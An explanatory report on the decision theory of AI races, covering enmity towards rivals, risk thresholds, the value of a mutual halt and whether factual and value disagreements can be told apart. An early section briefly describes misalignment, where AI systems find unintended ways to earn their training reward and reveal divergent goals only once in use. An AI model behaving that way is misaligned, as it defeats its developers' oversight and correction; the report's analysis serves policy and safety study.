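# When a rival's victory seems worse than catastrophe: risk tolerance and shared risk estimates in AI races

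## What does it mean to count a rival's victory as worse than catastrophe?

An AI race is a competition between companies or states to build advanced artificial intelligence first. Racing means giving up some safety for speed, for example through less testing, fewer people working on control, or an earlier release. Most of the literature focuses on the United States and China, and the prize is usually superintelligence, an AI system far better than humans at nearly all mental work. Some people who favour racing agree that such a system might bring disaster, but they accept the danger because they think a rival's victory would be as bad or worse. Their argument depends on values as well as technology, so technical forecasts alone cannot settle it.

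The danger they accept is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals other than those its makers intended. Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding behaviour that looks right, rather than writing the systems' goals by hand, and the reward is only a stand-in for what they want. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Very different goals can also produce the same good behaviour in training, so problems may appear only once the system is in use. A misaligned system need not be malicious to do harm, and Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric plant.

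The other fear is that a rival will build an AI system that works as intended and use it to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence could confer such an advantage only if it increased military power too quickly for others to match and left them unable to credibly threaten nuclear retaliation. Neither condition is certain. If AI spread gradually through economies, as industrial technology did, other states could keep up and coming second would be a setback. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, even as President Trump proclaims that whoever wins AI wins.

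### The outcomes an actor compares

An actor deciding whether to race faces four possible outcomes. It may build the technology first and keep control of it, or its rival may do the same. There may be a disaster, or a halt in which nobody builds the technology, at least for now. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) call the first three outcomes safe win, safe loss and catastrophe, and treat a pause as a choice that states make on the way to one of them.

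"Disaster" here means an outcome in which advanced AI ends or permanently ruins humanity's future, whether by escaping human control or in some other way. This differs from losing control of AI, which could have consequences as severe as human extinction, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), but need not be catastrophic. Computer viruses, for example, have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. AI could also cause a catastrophe while people remained in charge of it, for instance through malicious use.

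"Halt" can also mean two different things. Under unilateral restraint, one side slows or stops while the rival carries on, probably to either success or an accident. Under a verified mutual halt, both sides slow or stop and each can check the other. People who argue for racing often assume that unilateral restraint is the only kind available. Hunter Ash, whose case for racing appears in a 2026 forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, writes that compliance with a treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce and that "there is no pause button". If he is right, a state could prefer a mutual halt to every other outcome and still be unable to choose it.

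*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assigns a value of zero to a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, counts victory as a gain and doom as a loss, and calls it fairly conservative to assume that doom is nine times as bad as victory is good. On that scale, a world without superintelligence is already nine-tenths of the way from doom to victory, so winning would add relatively little. A commenter under the post objected that victory might be as good as doom is bad, or better, since the winner could use the resources of the reachable universe to pursue its own values. The commenter added that an individual leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. People who value victory that highly would give up much more by accepting a halt.

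### Weighing outcomes by their chances

Ranking the outcomes isn't enough to decide between racing and holding back, because both have uncertain results. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes likelihood from severity and notes that an improbable event can be just as worrying as a probable one if it is severe enough. Decision theorists combine the two by calculating expected utility. They give each possible result of a choice a number for how good it is, multiply that number by the result's probability, and add up the products.

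Suppose a guest is driving to a wedding. She values arriving on time at 1 and missing the wedding at 0. Roadworks on the motorway will certainly make her miss the ceremony but not the dinner, an outcome she values at 0.6. A mountain road would get her there on time unless snow traps her until the next day, and the forecast chance of that is 10 per cent. The expected value of the mountain road is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, which is higher than 0.6, so she takes it. If the chance of snow were 50 per cent, the expected value would drop to 0.5, and she should take the motorway.

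The bride's father is in the car behind, listening to the same forecast, and he and the guest agree completely about the weather. But he has promised to walk his daughter down the aisle, and for him arriving late is as bad as not arriving. The motorway therefore scores 0 for him, and the mountain road is better unless snow is certain.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early formal model of AI races, uses the term enmity, written *e*, for the quantity that separates these two drivers. The model assigns a value of 1 to a team's own successful AI project, 0 to an AI disaster, and 1 − *e* to a rival's success.

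| Enmity (*e*) | Value of a rival's safe victory (1 − *e*) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | As good as one's own |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | A real loss, but nearer to success than to disaster |
| 1 | 0 | As bad as disaster |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | Worse than disaster |

Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could exceed 1 if teams hate each other so much that they would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, but they don't cover that case in their paper.

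The word "enmity" is slightly misleading, since a government may have a high *e* without hating its rival, simply because it expects terrible things of a rival with unlimited power. A low *e* doesn't require friendship either. A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argued that a victorious rival would be unlikely to wipe out the losers, and that most of the losers' values would still shape the future if the two sides had many values in common. The victors' political enemies would probably fare worst, at least in the short term, so a leader may have a higher *e* than the population they govern.

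Other models use different units for the same comparison. Roussel and colleagues give a safe win the value 1, a safe loss the value 1 − *W*, where the winner's advantage *W* runs from 0 to 1, and catastrophe the value −*C*, where *C* may be larger than 1. They argue that a model that did not let *C* exceed 1 would treat uncontrolled superintelligence as no worse than subordination to a rival. Enmity (*e*) is the drop from winning to losing as a fraction of the drop from winning to disaster, which in their notation is *W* / (1 + *C*). If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good (*C* = 9), enmity is 0.1. The older scale can therefore also rank disaster far below defeat, and does so whenever *e* is small. Because *C* is a cost and so never below zero, Roussel and colleagues' model cannot represent an actor who would rather see disaster than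 the rival's victory.

### "Better dead than Red"

In the 1950s, American anti-communists expressed the view that a rival's victory is worse than catastrophe as "Better dead than Red", while campaigners for nuclear disarmament reversed the slogan. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) take the slogan to have implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. They warn that similar reasoning could push officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Given a stark choice to "risk omnicide or lose", where omnicide means the killing of everyone, some might take the gamble. Hendrycks and colleagues do not recommend it, and write that when several powers gamble this way, the result is global Russian roulette. Five independent attempts, each with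 a one-in-ten chance of disaster, carry a 41 per cent chance of at least one disaster.

The important word in the passage is "risking". A person can think defeat worse than a one-in-ten risk of nuclear war without thinking it worse than nuclear war, just as the wedding guest accepts a small chance of missing the whole wedding to avoid certainly being late. Taken literally, the slogan makes a much stronger claim, that death is better than life under communism. It is also about the speaker's own death, whereas omnicide would kill the rival's citizens too, and billions of people who never had a side in the contest.

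### Four claims behind one conclusion

An official who reasons in the way Hendrycks and colleagues describe could be relying on any of four claims:

1. The rival's victory would be bad.
2. The rival's victory would be as bad as disaster.
3. The rival's victory would be worse than disaster.
4. The risk of disaster is too small to matter.

Someone who thinks a rival's victory is bad, but less bad than catastrophe, has reason to race only while the chance of catastrophe stays below some limit, called their risk threshold. Someone who thinks the two are equally bad has reason to race whenever racing is less likely than holding back to lead to either one. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is on the verge of superintelligence and 90 per cent confident of controlling it, which leaves a 10 per cent chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival. If it holds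 back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead, resulting in either a loss of control or Chinese military dominance. A state that cares above all about its own survival counts each of these outcomes as the worst case, so it builds because that carries the lower risk.

The verdict depends on rating the two outcomes as equally bad. Suppose China would keep control of its system, the odds stay the same, and winning brings no benefit beyond safety. If American officials thought Chinese dominance less than half as bad as extinction, they would do better to hold back. Katzke and Futerman use the example to show how a self-interested state could knowingly endanger humanity, and they go on to argue that both countries would do better to cooperate.

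An actor who believed that a rival's victory would be *worse* than disaster would continue its own project even if it were certain that the project would end in disaster, as long as doing so kept the rival from winning. Whether any regime could be that bad is a question for moral philosophy.

The claim that the risk is too small to matter is a factual claim about technology, and its truth doesn't depend on which rival is ahead. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to hold something like it, dismissing superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. The evidence does little to justify that confidence. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome on the scale of a permanent loss of human control. In their own model, they set the risk that a racing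 state runs at 15 per cent. Surveys are weak evidence about a machine that nobody has built, but calling the risk negligible requires great confidence. Rose Hadshar, in a 2023 review that Rendall and colleagues quote, found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

Any of the four claims can lead to racing. Four hypothetical officials each assume, for simplicity, that racing guarantees their country will finish first and that holding back guarantees the rival will succeed safely. Holding back is then worth 1 − *e*, and racing is worth the probability of avoiding disaster.

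| What the official believes | Value of holding back | Own estimate of disaster | Value of racing | Choice | Choice if all accept a 40% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's victory is bad (*e* = 0.3) | 0.7 | 10% | 0.9 | Race | Hold back |
| It is as bad as disaster (*e* = 1) | 0 | 50% | 0.5 | Race | Race |
| It is worse than disaster (*e* = 1.5) | −0.5 | 90% | 0.1 | Race | Race |
| The risk is negligible (*e* = 0.1) | 0.9 | 1% | 0.99 | Race | Hold back |

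These officials would all vote the same way. Their differences appear only when they all accept the same estimate of the danger, 40 per cent, which makes racing worth 0.6 to each of them. Two then change their minds, while the other two don't, even though one had previously put the risk at 50 per cent and the other at 90 per cent.

Formal models conflict on whether agreement about the technical risk would change what real rivals do. Roussel and colleagues find that once states consider losing control bad enough, pausing serves each state's own interest. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He treats second place as worth about nothing and reasons that, since a disaster would strike both sides whichever of them caused it, its size doesn't affect the decision whether to go first. Roussel and colleagues also let both states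 choose at the outset between racing and pausing, whereas Tan starts with a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted.

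## How much risk of disaster would stopping a rival justify?

The four hypothetical officials faced a simple calculation because each assumed that racing guaranteed first place and that holding back would let the rival succeed without a disaster. In practice, a country can race and still lose, and a rival without competition may still cause a disaster. Allowing for both possibilities gives a more general answer to how much danger an actor should accept. The derivation below is original to this report, uses the scale from Armstrong and colleagues, and takes illustrative guesses as inputs.

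### The risk threshold

As before, an actor's own safe win is worth 1, disaster is worth 0 and the rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*. If the actor races, the race ends in disaster with chance *r*, whoever causes it. If there is no disaster, the actor wins with chance *p* and the rival wins with chance 1 − *p*. Racing is therefore worth

(1 − *r*) × [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*)], which simplifies to (1 − *r*) × [1 − (1 − *p*)*e*].

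Unilateral restraint hands the rival the win, unless the rival's project ends in disaster, which has chance *r*₀. Restraint is worth (1 − *r*₀)(1 − *e*). For any enmity below 1, the actor does better to race when

*r* < 1 − (1 − *r*₀)(1 − *e*) / [1 − (1 − *p*)*e*].

The right-hand side is the risk threshold, the highest chance of disaster at which racing still beats restraint.

Suppose the actor has a 60 per cent chance of winning, the rival working alone would run a 10 per cent risk of disaster, and enmity is 0.5. Restraint is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A race that avoids disaster is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Racing is better as long as (1 − *r*) × 0.8 is more than 0.45, which is true for a risk of disaster *r* of up to about 44 per cent. With the other numbers unchanged, the threshold is about 22 per cent at an enmity of 0.2 and 86 per cent at 0.9. An actor with no enmity would accept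 10 per cent, the same risk that the rival would run alone.

The chance of winning affects the threshold less than one might expect. At an enmity of 0.5, raising that chance from 60 to 90 per cent raises the threshold only from 44 to 53 per cent.

At an enmity of 1, restraint is worth nothing to an actor, so it would accept any risk of disaster short of certainty for a chance of winning. If an actor has a 60 per cent chance of winning and an enmity above 2.5, the 40 per cent chance of losing makes a race without disaster worse for it than disaster itself, so it should want the race to be as dangerous as possible. Hardly anyone who calls a rival's victory worse than extinction draws that conclusion, which is some reason to doubt that they mean it literally.

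### When the danger is the same either way

If racing adds no danger, *r* equals *r*₀, and the chance of avoiding disaster multiplies both options equally and drops out of the comparison. That leaves 1 − (1 − *p*)*e* for racing and 1 − *e* for restraint, so racing is better whenever the actor has any enmity and any chance of coming first. Two rivals who agreed that superintelligence carried a 90 per cent risk of disaster whoever built it would both still have reason to race, because only the *extra* risk from racing counts against it. Tan's finding that the size of a shared disaster doesn't affect the decision to go first is a version of the same result.

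This reasoning assumes that waiting leaves the risk unchanged. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assume the opposite in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), where AGI means artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most mental work. They argue that speed leaves less room for cautious development and less time for society to adapt. Their view seems the more plausible one if racing means cutting safety, as it usually does in this literature. In that case *r* exceeds *r*₀, and the question is how big the gap has to be to make waiting the better choice.

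How much extra risk an actor will accept to stop a rival depends on the risk the rival would run alone. An actor with an enmity of 0.2 and a 60 per cent chance of winning will give up at most 13 per cent of its chance of avoiding disaster. If the rival would run a 10 per cent risk, the actor tolerates 12 extra percentage points. At 50 per cent it tolerates between six and seven, and at 90 per cent only a little over one. Agreeing that the technology is very dangerous therefore doesn't by itself stop the race, but it does mean that each added point of risk takes away a larger share of the remaining chance of avoiding disaster.

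An actor may also believe that its rival is more careless, which makes *r*₀ larger than *r* and gives the actor a reason to race even without enmity. Someone who would be perfectly happy with the rival's safe win, but who sees a 30 per cent chance of the rival causing a disaster, should race at any risk below 30 per cent. Tan calls this incentive the saviour premium, and in his model it equals the cost of the disaster multiplied by the difference between the two sides' chances of building the system safely. He finds similar reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The size of the disaster now matters again, but a worse disaster strengthens the reason to race instead of weakening it. Both sides can believe that they are the safer one, though at least one must be wrong.

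### When both sides stop

So far the only alternative to racing has been to let the rival win. Under a verified mutual halt, the rival doesn't build superintelligence either. Suppose the actor values that outcome at 0.7, closer to its own victory than to disaster. It should then race only when

*r* < 1 − 0.7 / [1 − (1 − *p*)*e*].

With the same 60 per cent chance of winning, the threshold is about 24 per cent at an enmity of 0.2 and 12.5 per cent at 0.5. There is no threshold at 0.9, or at any enmity above 0.75, because the actor should prefer the halt even to a race with no risk of disaster.

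Hostility towards the rival now favours stopping, because a race gives the rival a 40 per cent chance of winning if there is no disaster, while a reliable halt gives it no chance. The more an actor fears the rival's victory, the more reason it has to want an agreement that reliably prevents it.

This reversal requires some doubt about who would win. An actor certain of victory has a threshold of 30 per cent however strong its enmity towards its rival, because it never expects to live under the rival's system. Overconfidence can therefore make a halt seem unattractive even to the people who most fear losing.

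It is also questionable to fix the halt's value at 0.7. A halt might be worth less to a hostile government than to a friendlier one, because the hostile government could find even an uneasy peace with its rival hard to bear. It might also expect the rival to cheat. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival secretly carries on and finishes first, running the same 10 per cent risk of disaster as before. The last column below shows the result.

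| Enmity (*e*) | Highest acceptable risk if the alternative is unilateral restraint | If it is a verified mutual halt | If it is a halt with a 50% chance of successful cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 22% | 24% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 12.5% | 28% |
| 0.9 | 86% | None | 38% |

With cheating that likely, greater hostility again makes racing more attractive. On these numbers, more hostile actors should be keener on the halt if the chance of successful cheating is below about 34 per cent, and less keen if it is higher. Verification therefore has to be fairly good, though not perfect, for fear of the rival to support an agreement.

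Roussel and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their published model, which has one threshold for a state whose rival pauses and another for a state whose rival races. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with a 15 per cent risk from racing and little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, their formulas imply that a state should join a pausing rival once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. It should pause while its rival races only once catastrophe is about 8.9 times as bad. These thresholds correspond to enmity levels of roughly 0.39 and 0.10. Between the two thresholds, each state does best to copy the other, so they could settle into a joint pause or a joint race.

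In that model, though, high enmity makes a state *more* likely to break a joint pause, because the pause makes the contest safe without cancelling it. One side still wins, and between equals the rival wins half the time, so a state that hates losing is tempted to sprint while the other waits. Enmity gives a state reason to stop only if stopping removes the prospect of the rival's victory, and a pause that merely postpones the contest might not do that.

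### What a halt costs

Two people who accept the same technical forecast may value a halt at 0.7, 0.95 or almost nothing, because they disagree about how much humanity would lose by not building superintelligence. If an actor doesn't mind who wins, or is certain to win itself, the highest risk of disaster it would accept to avoid a halt is 1 minus the halt's value. We can therefore estimate that value from research on how much risk society should take for the benefits of AI when no rival is involved.

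Stanford economist Charles Jones provides the best-known estimates. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he asks when faster economic growth would justify a chance of human extinction, and finds that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount to their wellbeing. When γ is 2 or more, each doubling adds less than the one before, and wellbeing cannot rise above a fixed limit, however much the person consumes.

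In Jones's first calculation, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction. An American today values a year of life at about $250,000, or six times a year's consumption. That ratio rises as people grow richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra goods. Jones shows that society should keep using AI until the ratio reaches 10, the growth rate divided by the risk. If γ is 1, people should stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the cumulative risk of extinction has reached 33 per cent. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and the cumulative risk is 4 per cent. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, they shouldn't use AI at all for either value of γ. Jones says he made up the two annual risk figures, so the contrast between the results matters more than any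 single result.

His second calculation replaces the annual risk with a one-time risk when society adopts AI. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that society should accept.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
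| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the two lower rows, wealth alone justifies very little risk. Jones (2025) explained why in a set of slides: "We do not need a 4th flat screen TV or a 3rd iphone." Medicine can justify more risk because a lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction are the same kind of benefit. The model counts a person's total risk of death, whether from cancer or an AI disaster.

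On the scale used above, a γ of 2 makes a halt worth about 0.95 if AI brings only growth, and 0.71 if it also halves the death rate. The assumed 0.7 is therefore close to the value for someone who expects both. At 0.95, a race offers almost no gain over a halt, and an actor with a 60 per cent chance of winning and an enmity above about 0.12 should prefer the halt even if the race carried no danger.

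Jones's figures are for someone with average American consumption. Poorer people gain more from each extra dollar, so he expects them to be more willing to gamble on AI and richer people to be less willing. Citizens of two rival countries might therefore accept different levels of risk, even if they agreed about the technology and felt the same about each other.

### Old age, illness and the value of speed

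The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) reaches far higher numbers in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He counts only people already alive and asks what would give them the longest lives. He puts their average remaining life expectancy at 40 years. If superintelligence went well, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching at once would then give them a longer life expectancy than never launching if the risk of universal death were below 97.1 per cent, because the chance of survival multiplied by 1,400 years would be more than 40 years.

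On the earlier scale, a permanent halt would be worth only 0.03 to such people. They would accept a risk of about 95 per cent to avoid it, even with an enmity of 0.9 and a 40 per cent chance of losing. This conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption about ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, Bostrom's limit would fall to 33.3 per cent.

Never launching is also an extreme alternative, and most of Bostrom's paper is about how long to wait while safety research continues. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and research reduces it by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50 per cent, the best delay is over nine years. Discounting future years of life at 3 per cent a year lengthens those delays to 2.6 and 11.3 years, because distant centuries of life then justify less risk now. Bostrom's simplest model also treats a coin toss between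 doubling one's remaining lifespan and dying immediately as a fair bet, though he concedes that few people would take it. Allowing for this risk aversion lengthens the delays again, but not by much at the level he takes from health economics.

He suggests developing the technology quickly, then being ready to pause before using it fully. During that pause, researchers could test the actual system. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong, including secret programmes, a shift of research to the military, and a temporary ban that becomes permanent.

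Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch than those who are healthy and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Under his formula, the difference can be large when the expected benefit is modest. If success added 20 years to every life, someone with five years left would gain from launching at any risk below 80 per cent, while someone with 60 years left would gain only at risks below 25 per cent. If success added 1,400 years, both limits would be above 95 per cent and age would hardly affect whether to launch. It would still affect when to launch, because a 90-year-old is much less likely than a 20-year-old to survive a ten-year delay.

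These are reasons to want superintelligence soon, but not necessarily reasons to beat a rival. A patient who needs an operation may want it quickly without caring which surgeon performs it. If a rival's safe system would cure everyone's diseases, people who care most about living longer should have low enmity and be fairly relaxed about coming second. They have reason to race only if they expect the rival to keep the cure to itself, take much longer to produce it, or make a long life not worth having.

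### Whether future generations count

Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, a loss that Bostrom deliberately leaves out of his 2026 calculations. In a 2003 paper, he showed that very long delays could be worthwhile for someone who counts all possible future people, if they made extinction less likely. Someone with that view could accept his medical assumptions and still consider a 1 per cent risk too high.

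The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the omission alarming. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accuses Bostrom of making reckless recommendations while reserving the option to disown them as mere consequences of one moral perspective. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like these risks in exchange for a thousand years of life, and thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom answered similar complaints in the discussion below *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, saying that he would not defend the perspective as correct and that it might form one part of a more complex view.

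Several commenters there objected that people alive today already want their children to flourish and humanity to continue, so a calculation that adds up only their years of life leaves out part of what *they* would lose. This objection requires no theory about the rights of unborn people. One participant replied that falling birth rates and weak climate policy show how little people care about the distant future. But people can care less about future people than present ones and still care whether there are any, and only complete indifference would justify leaving future people out of the calculation.

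Counting future generations can raise the acceptable risk as well as lower it. Jones considers an AI that immediately delivers infinite consumption, with γ at 2. If AI does nothing for health, giving more weight to the future cuts the highest acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation would enjoy the longer lives too. The 91 per cent figure comes from a model in which a 10 per cent chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would reject this equivalence, and that rejecting it could lower the limits.

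People willing to run a risk of disaster still have reason to reduce it where they can, even if they care only about the living. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million that American policymakers typically assign to a life, which implies that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. In most of the cases he considers, this justifies spending at least 1 per cent of national income every year on making AI safer, even when future generations are given no value.

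Leaders may not share the interests of the public they decide for. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity as a whole, but that selfish actors who valued their own survival should take bigger risks. He concluded that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the overall danger, since a selfish actor might launch sooner if its system were safer.

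### Attitudes to risk itself

Two people could agree on every probability and value in these calculations and still choose differently. Expected utility gives a 10% chance of disaster the same weight as a 10% chance of any other outcome. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may give more weight than this to a gamble's worse outcomes.

Her method starts with the value of the worst possible outcome, then adds each improvement on it, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. A cautious person's function might square the probability, so that a 90 per cent chance counts as 0.81 and a 50 per cent chance as 0.25. Evaluating the race this way, with the same inputs as before, lowers the thresholds against unilateral restraint from 22, 44 and 86 per cent to about 14, 23 and 56 per cent. Against a guaranteed halt worth 0.7,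 the threshold is about 10 per cent at an enmity of 0.2, and there is no threshold at 0.5.

Such a person is much harder to draw into a race, but caution has no effect on an actor whose enmity is exactly 1, because restraint then leads to the worst value whatever happens. Critics of Buchak's theory also object that it can lead someone to refuse free information before a decision, which seems strange for a rational person. Her defenders can reply that ordinary expected utility theory also has a strange implication, since it requires a person to be indifferent to the spread of outcomes once the values of those outcomes are fixed.

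Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people actually choose, whether or not they choose well. People judge results as gains or losses from some starting point, and they often gamble to avoid a certain loss. In one original experiment, 80 per cent of participants preferred a sure gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80 per cent chance of gaining 4,000. When the same sums were losses, 92 per cent preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000, even though the gamble's average loss was larger.

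A leader who believes that restraint means certain defeat is in a similar position. Racing offers a chance to escape the loss, which may tempt the leader to accept more danger than the formula recommends. The parallel is limited because the participants were choosing between hypothetical sums of money. Kahneman and Tversky also found that people tend to become cautious when the bad outcome is very unlikely, which is why they buy insurance. The theory therefore predicts reckless choices mainly when the leader thinks disaster is fairly likely, and it might even predict excessive caution about a one-in-a-thousand risk.

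How much risk a leader will accept depends heavily on the baseline they use to judge losses. A leader who takes national supremacy for granted will see a mutual halt as a loss, and may gamble to avoid it. But if the baseline is the present world, in which no country has superintelligence, the leader gives up nothing by agreeing to a halt that both sides keep.

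## Can a disagreement about facts be told apart from a disagreement about values?

Two governments, like the four hypothetical officials, can race for different reasons. Suppose that each faces a different rival, has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and thinks its rival would run a 10 per cent risk of disaster if left to work alone. The first government is optimistic about the technology. It puts the risk of disaster from racing at 5 per cent, and its enmity is only 0.2. The second puts that risk at 60 per cent but races because it is hostile to its rival, with an enmity of 0.9. Their risk thresholds are 22 and 86 per cent respectively. Each estimate is below the government's threshold, so both have good reason to race, given their own beliefs and values.

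Suppose both governments accept a new scientific estimate of 40 per cent, without changing their view of what their rivals would do alone. The optimistic government stops, because racing is worth 0.55 to it and restraint 0.72. The hostile government keeps racing, because racing is worth 0.38 to it and restraint only 0.09. An observer who knew only that both were racing could not have predicted which would stop.

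The optimistic government had a factual disagreement with the people who wanted it to hold back. They disagreed about what was true or likely, which evidence could in principle settle. The hostile government has an evaluative disagreement with them about how good or bad an outcome would be, and this can remain even when both sides agree on all the facts.

But a government that keeps racing after bad news isn't necessarily doing so because of its values. If the evidence also convinced the optimistic government that its rival would run a 35 per cent risk alone, its threshold would rise to 43 per cent, so it would keep racing at a risk of 40 per cent.

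Public opinion is just as hard to interpret. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, found that people who saw greater risk in AI were more supportive of military AI, the opposite of what its researchers had predicted. Some respondents may want their own side to have a dangerous technology before an adversary does. Others may have called AI risky when they meant only that it is important.

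### Why choices don't reveal beliefs

Economists usually infer beliefs from behaviour, and bets are the standard example. If a woman would rather win £100 if it rains than if it is sunny, she probably thinks rain is more likely. This inference assumes that £100 is worth the same to her in either weather. It can fail when the value of a prize depends on which outcome occurs, which economists call state-dependent utility.

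*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2017) discusses a surgeon, Mr Smith, whose wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. She wants to know what he thinks of her chances, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the result. Suppose he thinks the chances are even, but money would be worth only half as much to him if she died. A £100 bet on her survival is then worth twice as much to him as a £100 bet on her death. A man who valued money equally in both cases, and gave her a two-in-three chance, would bet the same way.

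Human extinction is the extreme case. A betting ticket that pays £1 million if everyone dies is worthless even to someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain, so its price can't show how likely anyone thinks extinction is.

Disagreements about facts and values are hard to tell apart because probabilities and values affect an expected-utility decision only through their products, and many different pairs give the same product, as Drèze (2018) explains in *Subjective Expected Utility with State-Dependent but Action/Observation-Independent Preferences*. A similar problem arises in a race. An observer who assumes that a racing government has an enmity of 0.2 will conclude that it expects a risk below 22 per cent. If the observer assumes 0.9 instead, the same conduct is compatible with an estimate of 85 per cent.

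Telling a disagreement about facts from one about values requires seeing how people choose when the odds change. Drèze imagines a sailor about to cross the Atlantic from Bermuda to the Azores as a storm builds. The storm may miss his route, do minor damage, or break his mast. His bets alone can't show how likely he thinks each result is, because they also depend on how much money would matter to him afterwards. But he could take on a volunteer crew, which would make a broken mast less likely, or wait for tomorrow's forecast. In Drèze's example, seeing what he would choose about both options, but not just one, gives enough information to separate his beliefs from his values. Drèze accepts that the conditions this method needs won't hold in many real situations.

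Another way to separate beliefs from values is to ask about hypothetical odds. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) shows how to derive both by comparing a person's actual preferences with their preferences under hypothetical probabilities. For an AI race, an interviewer could specify the chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe if the rival proceeded alone, then ask a government how high the risk from racing would have to be for it to stop. With the numbers used above, an answer of 44 per cent implies an enmity of 0.5. If that government is racing under those conditions, it presumably believes the risk is below 44 per cent.

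According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices*, the method doesn't guarantee a unique answer about what the person believes, because it relies on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probabilities, although a related method by Karni and Schmeidler does. A government can also answer the method's questions however it likes, because they are hypothetical. Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond actual choices. If he is right, a foreign intelligence service that recorded every decision a government made could still be unsure whether that government was complacent about AI or terrified of its rival.

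Experimenters can avoid some of this uncertainty by setting the odds themselves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of online participants chose between safe and unsafe development in each round of a race. The experimenters set the maximum risk of a setback at 10, 60 or 90 per cent, showed players the risk they had built up, and measured their general willingness to gamble beforehand. When two players shown the same risk behave differently, different risk estimates are unlikely to be the reason. The main finding, that falling behind leads people to take unsafe options, therefore suggests that position in a race affects behaviour even when everyone can see the danger. But a setback in this game hit only the player who took the risk, so the experiment can't show how people would weigh a rival's victory against a disaster for everyone.

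### What Aumann's theorem covers

A theorem in Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) seems to imply that reasonable rivals would end up agreeing. In the theorem, two people start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either sees any evidence. Each then learns different things and updates their probability for some event. If their new probabilities are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. "Common knowledge" means that both people know the two probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. They don't have to share their evidence, because each person's probability is itself evidence about what that person has seen.

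The event could be an AI disaster, or a rival's use of its lead to dominate other countries. The theorem doesn't apply to how bad either would be. The optimistic and hostile governments could meet all its conditions, agree on a probability of 40 per cent, and still do opposite things.

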